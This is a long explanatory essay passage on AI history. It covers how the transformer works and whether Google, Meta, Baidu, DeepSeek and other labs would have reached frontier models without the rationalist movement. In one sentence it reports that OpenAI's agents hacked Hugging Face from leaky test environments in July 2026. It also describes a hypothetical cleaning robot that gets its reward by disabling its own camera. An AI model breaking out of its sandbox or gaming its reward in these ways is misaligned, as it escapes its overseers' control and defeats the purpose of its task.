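The recurrent networks of the time were slow because they read words in order. A recurrent network updates a running summary of the sentence after each word, and it can't start on word 30 until it has the summary from word 29. As a result, a GPU that can do thousands of calculations at once is idle much of the time. Distant words are also hard to connect, because information from word 1 must survive 29 updates to reach word 30.

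*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the running summary and kept only attention. To put "Paul dropped the cup and it broke" into French, a translator has to work out that "it" means the cup, not Paul, and write "elle", because the French word for cup is feminine. The calculation for "it" goes as follows.

1. The network starts with a list of numbers for each word. It multiplies every list by three tables of learned parameters, which gives each word a **query**, a **key** and a **value**.
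2. It compares the query for "it" with the key for every word, by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Suppose the scores are 2 for "Paul", 6 for "cup" and 0 for "broke", and leave out the other words.
3. It divides the scores by the square root of the length of a key. With keys of four numbers that means dividing by 2, which gives 1, 3 and 0. Without this step, long keys would produce very large scores, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that these made training difficult.
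4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Here they are about 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04.
5. The network adds up the three values in those proportions. The new list of numbers for "it" therefore consists mostly of information about the cup.

For a whole sentence, this becomes one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V are tables that hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, and dₖ is the length of a key. The calculation for "it" doesn't depend on the calculation for "and", so a chip can process every word at once. Most of the computation is multiplying large tables, which GPUs and TPUs do best.

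Each layer does this eight times in parallel with a different set of learned tables each time, so one set can link pronouns to nouns while another links verbs to their objects. A small ordinary network then processes each word separately. The standard version stacks six such layers to read the original and six more to write the translation. Attention does not account for word order, so the designers added to each word a pattern of numbers that marks its position.

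During training, the network has the correct translation, so it can learn to predict all of its words at once, with a mask that hides later words from each prediction. In use, it still produces one word at a time. Long texts take much more computation because the network compares each word with every word in the text, which means 900 comparisons for 30 words and a million for 1,000.

### Scores and cost

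Vaswani and colleagues compared the transformer with earlier systems on two public tests. An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. The last column gives the estimated amount of computation used in training for French.

| System | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2016 system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Facebook's 2017 system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
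| Google's mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Facebook's ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, small | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The table's compute figures are useful mainly for comparing one row with another, since Epoch AI's estimate for Google's 2016 system is almost 50 times higher than the table's. On German, the small transformer beat every earlier system after 12 hours of training on one machine with eight GPUs. On French, the small version fell behind, and the large version's lead is less certain because the paper gives its score as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another. Even at 41.0, the large version came within half a point of Facebook's ensemble with about a fiftieth of the compute.

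The large version took three and a half days to train on the same eight GPUs. Many universities could have afforded that, though not necessarily the many trial versions before it. Shazeer told Patel that a leading lab now has perhaps a million times as much compute as the transformer needed. The transformer therefore depended far less on a rich backer than GPT-3 did. The team also put its code online, so other labs could build on the design straight away.

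### Whether the idea was in the air

About 23 minutes into the interview, Patel asked whether big ideas like this one are inevitable. Shazeer said the idea felt "in the air", mentioning earlier work on attention and on networks with a separate memory, but added that some group still has to do it. Dean called such ideas "partially in the air", explaining that a researcher with a new problem borrows from several existing lines of work and then has to solve whatever they leave open.

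The two men have little reason to play down their own company's achievement, and the paper's references support them. By 2017 several groups had used attention to relate the words of a single sentence to one another, and one Google team had used attention without a recurrent network. DeepMind and Facebook had each built a translation network without recurrence, using a method borrowed from image recognition. Those networks take more steps to connect words that are further apart, whereas a transformer connects any two words in one step.

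Three companies were working on the same bottleneck, and two of them had parallel systems without the transformer. If the Google team had never formed, another group would probably have tried attention alone within a year or two. This is a guess, since nobody knows how long that idea would have looked unpromising. Meanwhile, companies would have had designs that trained quickly on GPUs and translated nearly as well as the transformer, although it is unclear whether those designs would have scaled to something like GPT-3.

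### Links to AGI risk

Concern about AGI had reached Google Brain by June 2016, so the lab is not a clean comparison. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), released that month, lists Google Brain as the employer of three of its six authors: Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané. Christiano, by then at Berkeley, was another author. Amodei and Olah later helped to found Anthropic.

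"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists five ways a well-meant system could cause harm, using the example of a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess, for instance, might switch off its own camera. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the public debate about superintelligence but thought that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to study accidents. People with rationalist connections were thus working on safety at Brain and describing it in terms that would not alarm their colleagues.

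Google also had links to the Singularity Summit. Kurzweil, who had spoken at the first Summit, joined the company in December 2012. He called Dean a collaborator, though Rice's *Timeline of Google Brain* leaves open whether Kurzweil was ever on the team. Norvig, the research director who had courted Hinton, spoke at the Summit in 2007.

None of this seems to have affected the transformer. "Attention Is All You Need" has eight authors, none of whom wrote the safety paper, and it cites no work on AI risk. Amodei had left for OpenAI in 2016. Olah was still at Brain in 2017, but he was studying what image networks had learned. The transformer paper describes plans to apply the design to images, audio and video next, and does not mention general intelligence.

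Shazeer did have that ambition early. He told Patel that a friend from graduate school made a New Year's resolution in 2000 to live to the year 3000 by inventing AI, and Shazeer thought this was a good idea. He joined Google that year, hoping to earn enough to do AI research for as long as he liked. The resolution came about six months before Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute.

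If the rationalists influenced the transformer, they most plausibly did so indirectly, through DeepMind, which may have needed Thiel's money to survive. When Shazeer gave Patel examples of ideas that were in the air, the first was DeepMind's neural Turing machine. Nal Kalchbrenner, a DeepMind researcher, also commented on the transformer paper. But the attention method came from Bengio's group, and the transformer paper doesn't cite the neural Turing machine. Without DeepMind, the transformer would very likely still have appeared at about the same time.

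The founding of OpenAI may even have slowed Brain down. Sutskever, one of the three people behind Google's 2014 translation network, left Brain for OpenAI at the end of 2015. Without the rationalists, he might well still have been at Brain when his colleagues designed the transformer, and he could have used Google's computers to experiment with it.

### BERT, T5, PaLM and Gemini

Google then built larger and more general language models. BERT, published in October 2018, was trained to fill in words hidden from ordinary text, using the words on both sides of each gap. That made it good at interpreting text, and Google soon used it in its search engine, but it was not designed to generate text.

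T5, released a year later, could generate text. It treated every task as turning one piece of text into another, so a single model could translate, summarise and answer questions. It was trained on text from Common Crawl, and the largest version had 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as GPT-2. Shazeer was one of its authors, and so was Sharan Narang, who had helped find Baidu's power law. Narang, at least, brought experience with scaling to Google's language models that had not come through OpenAI.

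PaLM followed in April 2022, almost two years after GPT-3, with 540 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. By then Google also had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA. These models are weaker evidence than the transformer about what Google would have done alone, because from 2018 onwards each company was reacting to the other. OpenAI had published its first GPT model four months before BERT, and BERT's designers made one version the same size as that model for comparison.

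Google's delay was partly due to how it divided its computing power. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, the hosts told Dean that a former OpenAI executive who had later worked at Google thought OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one project, whereas everyone at Google had a quota of compute. Dean somewhat agreed. He recalled arguing in a one-page memo that Google was being "stupid" to split its compute and its best people among several groups. Brain had large language models, other researchers had models that combined text with images, and DeepMind had projects of both kinds.

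Google merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The merged lab built Gemini, which now competes with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Much of Gemini's technical basis came from Brain, including the transformer, the TPU, mixture of experts, and distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller, cheaper one. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Dean also traces Gemini's aims to Pathways, a Brain project to build one very large model for many tasks and media. DeepMind contributed Chinchilla, the 2022 model behind the finding that training data should grow as fast as model size, and Flamingo, which could discuss pictures. DeepMind also brought long experience of training systems by trial and error, as in AlphaGo.

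Credit can be divided only roughly between Brain and DeepMind, because people moved between them. Oriol Vinyals, for example, helped build the 2014 translation network at Brain, later led work on general models at DeepMind, and then became one of Gemini's leaders. Much of this history also comes from the recollections of Dean, who worked at Brain. Still, if Google had never bought DeepMind, it would have had the design, chips and people to train a model like PaLM. When it would have put most of its compute behind a single model is less clear, since it did that only after OpenAI had shown how much such a model could do.

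## Facebook AI Research under Yann LeCun

Facebook is a better guide than Google to what companies would have done without the rationalists, because Google owned DeepMind, and a few researchers at Google Brain worried about AGI. Facebook AI Research (FAIR) had money, talent and chips, and its founding director, LeCun, dismisses the idea that AI might wipe out humanity. FAIR built good language models, but it built large ones only after OpenAI had.

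### What Facebook wanted

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had hoped to buy DeepMind. In Fortune's video interview *Mark Zuckerberg wanted to buy DeepMind* (2024), he recalls that Hassabis played him off against Google to get a good price, "so we kind of did it ourselves". But Zuckerberg was already hiring before Google bought DeepMind. Facebook announced FAIR on 9 December 2013, and the sale went through the following month.

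Zuckerberg also had reasons for starting the lab that were unrelated to DeepMind. According to Columbia University's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*, some Facebook engineers were experimenting with neural networks for images, and the results impressed him. He hired Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had helped build the YouTube network at Google Brain, and then LeCun. The Conversation's *Are you an expert in machine learning* described the lab as Zuckerberg's response to Google, which had used deep learning to let people search their own photos for bicycles, dogs and sunsets.

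Facebook's stated aims were commercial. Zuckerberg told investors in October 2013 that a new working group would "help make sense of all the content that people share", NDTV reported in *Facebook unveils plans for an artificial intelligence lab in partnership with NYU*. He also wanted services that could answer questions and feel more natural to use. In *Facebook Taps NYU's LeCun To Lead AI Lab* (2013), MediaPost expected LeCun's work to help Facebook choose what to show people in their news feeds. The company put the lab in California, London and New York.

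Without DeepMind, Zuckerberg would have had one less reason to start a lab, but he would very probably still have started one at about the same time.

### LeCun on extinction and on language models

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned about the technology's risks, but LeCun is not. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents, including one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun replied that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them, inside test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He called effective altruism "super toxic" and Amodei "deluded".

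LeCun is also well known for his doubts about language models. He told an audience in Paris that they handle strings of symbols well and can pass exams but will not lead to real intelligence. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. LeCun wants to build "world models" instead, which are meant to understand physical surroundings as a child or an animal does.

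LeCun gave these interviews after leaving the company, but he doubted language models before then. In 2022, Branwen complained that LeCun scoffed at scaling and denied that general intelligence exists.

The two opinions are logically independent. A researcher could expect language models to reach AGI and think the result safe, or fear AGI and expect it to come from some other method. This matters for interpreting FAIR's record because only the opinion about AGI's danger concerns the subject rationalists are known for.

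### A near miss in translation

In May 2017, weeks before Google's transformer paper, *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli et al., 2017) described a translation network that also did without recurrence. The network used convolution, the method LeCun had developed for images in the late 1980s, and Gehring and colleagues thanked him for helpful discussions.

A convolution computes a new list of numbers for each word from that word and its close neighbours. With a five-word window, the first layer covers five words and each further layer adds four, so six layers cover 25. As with the transformer, a GPU can process the whole sentence at once during training.

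The network had several other features now associated with the transformer. Every layer of the half that wrote the translation used attention to look back at the original sentence, with the same multiply-and-softmax calculation. The designers also added numbers marking each word's position. In a smaller version of the network, using attention in all five of those layers gave a BLEU score of 21.6, compared with 20.2 to 21.3 when only one layer used it, and slowed training by just 4%.

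So FAIR's researchers knew that attention took little computation and that more of it helped. Google's team went further and used attention between the words of a single sentence, where Gehring and colleagues had kept convolutions.

That step made a large difference in training. FAIR's network translated about nine times faster than Google's 2016 system on a comparable GPU, but its French version took about 37 days to train on eight GPUs, more than ten times as long as the large transformer took on eight newer ones. For German, the small transformer scored better than FAIR's network and, by Vaswani and colleagues' estimates, took about a third of the computation to train.

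FAIR's researchers were trying to translate and summarise text, and were perhaps one idea behind Google's team. This strengthens the case that another group would soon have tried a network that used only attention if Google's team had not. It is weaker evidence of who would have made such a network a thousand times bigger.

### PyTorch, RoBERTa and a copy of GPT-3

FAIR also supplied tools to its rivals. In 2017 it released PyTorch, free software for building and training neural networks, which OpenAI adopted as its standard in 2020.

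In 2019 FAIR researchers took Google's BERT, kept the design almost unchanged, and trained it for longer on about ten times as much text. The resulting model, RoBERTa, performed clearly better than BERT. So almost a year before GPT-3, FAIR had its own evidence that more data and training improved a model. By 2021 Facebook's largest language models were a dense model with 13 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 1.1 trillion, only some of which were used for each token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used all of them for every token.

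In May 2022 Facebook, by then renamed Meta, introduced OPT, a set of language models whose largest was meant to roughly match GPT-3 (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). The team largely followed the settings that OpenAI had published. Companies were offering access to such models only through paid services, and the team wanted outsiders to be able to study them and their harms, including bias and toxic language. They gave away the models with up to 66 billion parameters and offered the largest to researchers on request.

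They also published the logbook of the training run, which shows how hard it was to follow a known recipe. The team used 992 Nvidia A100 chips. Because machines kept failing, the researchers had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times over two months and take more than 100 machines out of service. They estimated that the system had restarted itself at least 70 more times.

Sometimes the model's error rose sharply, and the researchers would go back to an earlier saved copy and lower the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters. They tried a different training algorithm partway through, but progress stalled and they switched back.

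By a rough calculation, Zhang and colleagues' chips could have completed the training in 25 days without these problems, running at the best speed they reported. Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP for 175 billion parameters and the 300 billion tokens in the training schedule.

The finished model, OPT-175B, roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of 16 language tests when given no worked examples. It did worse on a few others, and the remaining tests were too small or too erratic to settle much. It was better than GPT-3 at detecting hate speech but slightly more prone to stereotypes. The OPT paper has 19 authors, so a fairly small team could reproduce GPT-3, given two years, a published method and Meta's chips.

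### LLaMA and Llama 3.1

Meta copied less in its next model, which did much better. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) started from DeepMind's finding that most large models had been trained on too little text for their size. They used even more text than DeepMind had recommended, because a small model costs more to train to a given standard but less to run afterwards, which saves money for a company that serves it to many people. Their 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion tokens.

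Meta's researchers trained LLaMA only on public data, 82% of it from Common Crawl. Training the largest model, with 65 billion parameters, took about 21 days on 2,048 GPUs. It was competitive with DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, which was eight times its size. On a broad exam of academic subjects, it scored a few points below both, perhaps because Meta had trained it on far fewer books. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single GPU.

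LLaMA came out in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. Its training data includes copies of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022, which suggests that the project did not begin as a reaction to ChatGPT. But it did build on other labs' work. Touvron and colleagues credit GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-Neo, an open copy of OpenAI's design, for their three main changes to the transformer.

By July 2024 Meta was spending on a much larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the compute for Llama 3.1, and the other two compute figures here come from the six-operations rule.

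| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

Meta's engineers deliberately kept the design plain. They chose an ordinary transformer over a mixture of experts because it was less likely to become unstable during training, and they used scaling laws fitted on small models to choose the size of the big one and the mix of text. These are the scores, in per cent, that Meta reported on four of its tests:

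| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 89.0 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |

Llama 3.1 beat a January 2024 version of GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 tests in Meta's main comparison. It was about level with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, beating GPT-4o on nine of the 16 tests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight of the 15 that had scores for both models. It trailed the two rivals in programming and graduate-level science. These results fit the one-point gap in Epoch AI's index. In the paper, Meta also says it hopes that releasing the model will speed up "a responsible path" to AGI.

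### Llama 4, and Meta without LeCun

Critics called Llama 4, released in April 2025, a flop and accused Meta of gaming the tests. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him as saying that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun blamed Zuckerberg's pressure to move quickly, according to Windows Central's *Former chief AI scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang young and inexperienced*.

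Zuckerberg then created Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta paid roughly $14–15 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's young founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new lab (Particle.news, *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*). LeCun, who now reported to Wang, left Meta in late 2025 and raised $1.03 billion (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026) for his own company, AMI Labs, to work on world models.

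Meta recovered quickly. It released Muse Spark, the new lab's first model, in April 2026, and two stronger models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, in October. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and just below Claude Opus 5.5's 58. The models power Muse Code, a programming tool, and Meta plans to bring Muse Wonder to its personal agent, Muse. In November, Meta released Muse Ember, a smaller model for routine agent work.

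Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes 14 months of rebuilding from the ground up and a new data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power. It attributes the new models' success on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which is close to the view LeCun had spent years arguing against. Unlike Llama, the Wonder models are proprietary, so Meta did not keep giving away its best models after the reorganisation.

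### Why the large models came late

FAIR's record supports the claim that a lab can get near the frontier without fearing AGI. It gives weaker support to the claim that such a lab would have got there unaided, because OPT was a deliberate copy of GPT-3 and LLaMA relied on a DeepMind result. Without OpenAI and DeepMind, Meta's engineers would have had to discover for themselves that these models were worth the money.

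Meta took two years to match GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published how it worked. In 2022 Branwen found this puzzling, because FAIR's researchers were clearly capable, the company was buying huge numbers of GPUs, and some of FAIR's best work on sound and video relied on scale. He thought FAIR was adopting scaling reluctantly, because it could no longer get publishable results any other way. He also suspected that LeCun's public scorn discouraged enthusiasts from proposing anything daring, and noted that Zuckerberg was preoccupied with the "metaverse", his plan for shared virtual worlds.

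Many others shared FAIR's doubts. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's essay for GPT-3's second anniversary, says the usual reaction to the GPT-3 paper was that OpenAI had wasted a huge amount of computing power for moderate gains.

Someone who thinks the rationalists made little difference can reply that LeCun's opinion of language models explains the delay, not his opinion of AI doom. DeepMind is the best evidence for this. Despite its rationalist links, it also neglected large language models until 2020, and Hassabis had similar doubts about them. A different director at FAIR, equally unworried about extinction but more interested in text, might have trained something like GPT-3 years earlier. Meta's progress after LeCun left also supports this view, though the billions Zuckerberg spent on people and data centres could account for much of it.

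The reply is persuasive about Facebook, but it gives weaker support to the claim that frontier AI would have arrived on time. Without the rationalists, LeCun would still have been running FAIR and doubting language models, and there would have been no GPT-3 to prove him wrong. The date depends more on whether some other company would have moved faster than on why Facebook was slow.

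## Baidu, DeepSeek and other Chinese labs

China had several companies rich enough to move faster than Facebook, and hardly any rationalists. If one of those companies had developed large language models on its own, that would be far better evidence than a thought experiment. It would have to be independent of OpenAI as well as of the rationalists, because a company that copies OpenAI depends on whatever led to OpenAI. Baidu comes closest, since it was using deep learning three years before OpenAI existed.

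### Baidu's early start

Kai Yu, who later contacted Hinton, opened a deep learning lab in Beijing in the summer of 2012. By November, weeks before the auction of Hinton's company, Baidu was using neural networks for voice search, which cut recognition errors by a quarter. According to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014), a similar change cut errors in reading printed characters by almost a third, which made Baidu's translation app much better at reading restaurant menus. Another network predicted which advertisements people were likely to click, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors in April 2014 that it had helped to raise profits. Yang and Yu's *Demos of Deep Learning Technologies at Baidu IDL* also lists image search, web search and a photo app among the products that used deep learning.

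In May 2014, Baidu announced that Andrew Ng would become its chief scientist (Baidu, 2014). He would run its Beijing lab, formerly the Institute of Deep Learning, and a new one in Sunnyvale, California. The company planned to spend $300 million over five years on the Sunnyvale lab and a neighbouring development office.

Ng was not a rationalist. Besides making his remark about overpopulation on Mars, he told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't mind people forming committees to study killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it" (Fortune, 2016). A year earlier, the LessWrong post *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* had quoted his view that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away.

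The Sunnyvale lab was Chinese mainly in its ownership. Ng had helped start Google Brain, and Adam Coates, who led the lab under him, had followed him from Stanford. The lab's record is good evidence of what a company would do without rationalists in charge, but not of what researchers in China would have found without American help.

### What Amodei noticed there

Amodei joined Ng's group in late 2014. In an interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he recalled that he had read Kurzweil and some of Yudkowsky's early writing by about 2005, but that AI seemed too far from working to be worth his time until AlexNet.

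Dario Amodei's assignment at Baidu was to build the best speech recogniser he could, with plenty of recordings and GPUs. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it new data, and he kept seeing the same patterns. He thinks the assignment helped because young academics have to make their names with clever new ideas, and enlarging a network doesn't count as one. He told Fridman in *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that it was almost "beginner's luck", since everyone around him was saying that the field still lacked the right algorithms.

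*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described the system that came out of this work. Amodei is listed first only because the names are in alphabetical order. One neural network replaced a chain of hand-designed components and turned sound directly into letters or Chinese characters. The team trained it on 11,940 hours of English and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. Its networks had up to 11 layers and needed nearly eight times as much computation per recording as the previous version. Errors in English fell by up to 43%, and on several tests the system was about as accurate as paid human transcribers.

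A single training run took tens of exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ operations). This would have taken one GPU three to six weeks, so the team used 8 or 16 at a time and finished in three to five days. GPT-3 later took roughly ten thousand times as much computation, but Baidu's researchers were already treating scale as a method. They listed it as one of three things to work on, along with the design of the network and the amount of labelled data.

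At first, Amodei did not think the pattern went beyond speech. Shortly before OpenAI began, he met Sutskever, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn", which Amodei took to mean that the pattern was general. By 2017 he had seen it again in a video game and in robotics, and OpenAI's first GPT model then convinced him that it also held for language. When Patel asked why so few other people had reached the same conclusion, Amodei said he didn't know and that it might have been random.

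Amodei therefore made the observation at Baidu but reached the wider conclusion after leaving. The rationalists didn't lure him away from Baidu either, at least not directly. He told the investment firm a16z that he spent a year at Google Brain before joining OpenAI. Baidu kept studying scale without him. Sharan Narang, who co-wrote the speech paper with Amodei, helped find Baidu's 2017 power law, but the company didn't act on the result by training a giant language model.

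### PanGu and Wu Dao

Chinese researchers trained models of GPT-3's size within about a year of its publication. In April 2021, the telecoms company Huawei and its research partners introduced PanGu-α, whose largest version had 207 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) wrote in *PanGu-α* that GPT-3 and their own preliminary experiments had inspired their choice of design. They also followed OpenAI's practice for filtering out low-quality text. They wanted another model like GPT-3 because OpenAI limited access to the original, and because about 93% of the words in its training data were English.

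Much of the engineering was their own. They knew of only three Chinese text collections above 100 gigabytes, all too small, so they gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw data and filtered it down to 1.1 terabytes. They trained the model on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips instead of Nvidia's, using software that divided the work among the chips in several ways at once. But they tested only the two smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, on a wide range of language tasks. The largest version's size doesn't show that it was as capable as GPT-3.

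Two months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0. It had 1.75 trillion parameters, which the academy advertised as ten times as many as GPT-3. The comparison favors Wu Dao, because it was a mixture-of-experts model and didn't use most of its parameters at any one time.

By 2021, China had the skill, the text and the chips for very large models, and Huawei built one the size of GPT-3 a year before Meta did. But the PanGu and Wu Dao teams were both comparing their work with GPT-3, which OpenAI had already made public.

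### A hedge fund with 10,000 chips

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, came out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied AI at Zhejiang University and was already sure in 2008 that AI would change the world. In his first public interview, in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the journalist Lily Yu (2023) asked why a fund would hoard graphics chips.

Liang said High-Flyer had built up its computing power gradually. The firm had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. In 2021 it put a billion yuan, about $155 million, into a cluster of roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Trading alone would have needed only a few GPUs. Liang attributed the rest to curiosity about what AI could do, and compared the cluster to a piano that a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play.

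His associates were unimpressed. Fortune (2025) repeats a business partner's account, first given to the Financial Times, of a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips to train his own models and couldn't explain why. The partner had thought only giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba could do this.

High-Flyer could have trained something like GPT-3 very quickly. Meta's copy of GPT-3 would have taken 25 days to train on 992 A100s if nothing had gone wrong. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 A100s would have taken two and a half days. But Liang only began hiring for a language-model lab at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT became popular. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would "explore the essence of AGI", Fortune reports, and set up DeepSeek a month later. One of the new lab's first aims was to replicate GPT-4.

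OpenAI also influenced the chip purchase. Liang told Lily Yu that AlexNet had started a new era for insiders, and that GPT-3 then made it clear that AI would need a lot of compute. High-Flyer bought its first thousand cards before GPT-3 and the other nine thousand after it.

### Liang's motives

Liang wants to build AGI. He told Lily Yu that human thinking may be a process of weaving language, in which case a language model could lead to human-like intelligence. He doubted he could find a commercial reason for the work, and venture capitalists, who wanted products soon, were reluctant to fund it, so High-Flyer did. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised $7 billion (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

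Fear of AGI seems to play no part at DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, introducing a 2024 interview with Liang, points out that the company's mission statement talks about "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity" and doesn't mention safety. In July 2026, what appeared to be the minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors leaked. Bloomberg had not verified them, but ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* observes that, if they are genuine, the dangers of AGI never came up.

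Liang's case supports both sides of the argument. Yudkowsky had no visible influence on his ambition, which fits the premise that many people in computing wanted to build a thinking machine anyway. But Liang also spent heavily years before he had a customer, as the opposing argument predicts a believer would. He told Lily Yu that large companies usually train models when they have a business need. Some Chinese cloud providers built facilities for large-scale training only in 2022, once firms working on self-driving cars wanted to rent them. Belief in AGI seems to have mattered in China as well, though rationalists were not the ones who spread it.

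DeepSeek's founder was also unusual. Few countries have a hedge-fund billionaire who will build a supercomputer out of curiosity, and nobody knows how many such people there would have been had history gone differently. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next* advised against seeing a larger pattern in what the lab has done.

### From V2 to V4

DeepSeek first became widely known in May 2024 with V2, which used a new form of attention that needed only 5–13% of the usual memory. The idea began as one young researcher's personal interest, and a team spent months making it work. Liang said that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. The model was so cheap to run that ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their prices.

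V3 followed in December. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the six-operations rule took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3 but less than a tenth as much as Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip. This covers only the successful training run, not salaries, earlier experiments or the price of the cluster. On a set of four tests, SemiAnalysis scored V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, then seven months old, at 95.5.

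In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had launched a similar model, o1, four months earlier, but hid the reasoning from users and did not publish its method. DeepSeek trained R1 by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. It published the method and the model, and let users read the reasoning.

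R1 made the technique available to everyone, but OpenAI had already shown that it worked. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo similarly considered R1 comparable to o1 and remarkably cheap, but not a founding breakthrough like the transformer.

DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and previews of V4-Pro and V4-Flash in April 2026. Willison (2026), a programmer, described V4 as "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price".

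### Other labs, and the distance to the frontier

Some of DeepSeek's competitors have closer personal ties to American labs. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023 and makes the Kimi models, had worked at Google Brain and Facebook AI Research. Zhou Jingren, the technology chief of Alibaba's cloud business, which makes the Qwen models, had spent years at Microsoft. Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019, and one of its founders, Tang Jie, led the work on Wu Dao.

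These companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download and run them. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, the gap between open and closed models is a rough measure of how far China is behind.

Estimates of the gap range from about three to ten months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart from mid-2026, shows that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the Artificial Analysis index score of a model OpenAI had released 3.4 months earlier. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* estimated the gap from 17 benchmarks, at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide, because a company can't tune its model to questions it hasn't seen.

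These figures measure how fast a lab can follow another, which is a different ability from going first. A short gap therefore does not show that China would have got there within a year of America whatever happened. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" as the closed ones keep moving ahead.

### Why followers are weak evidence

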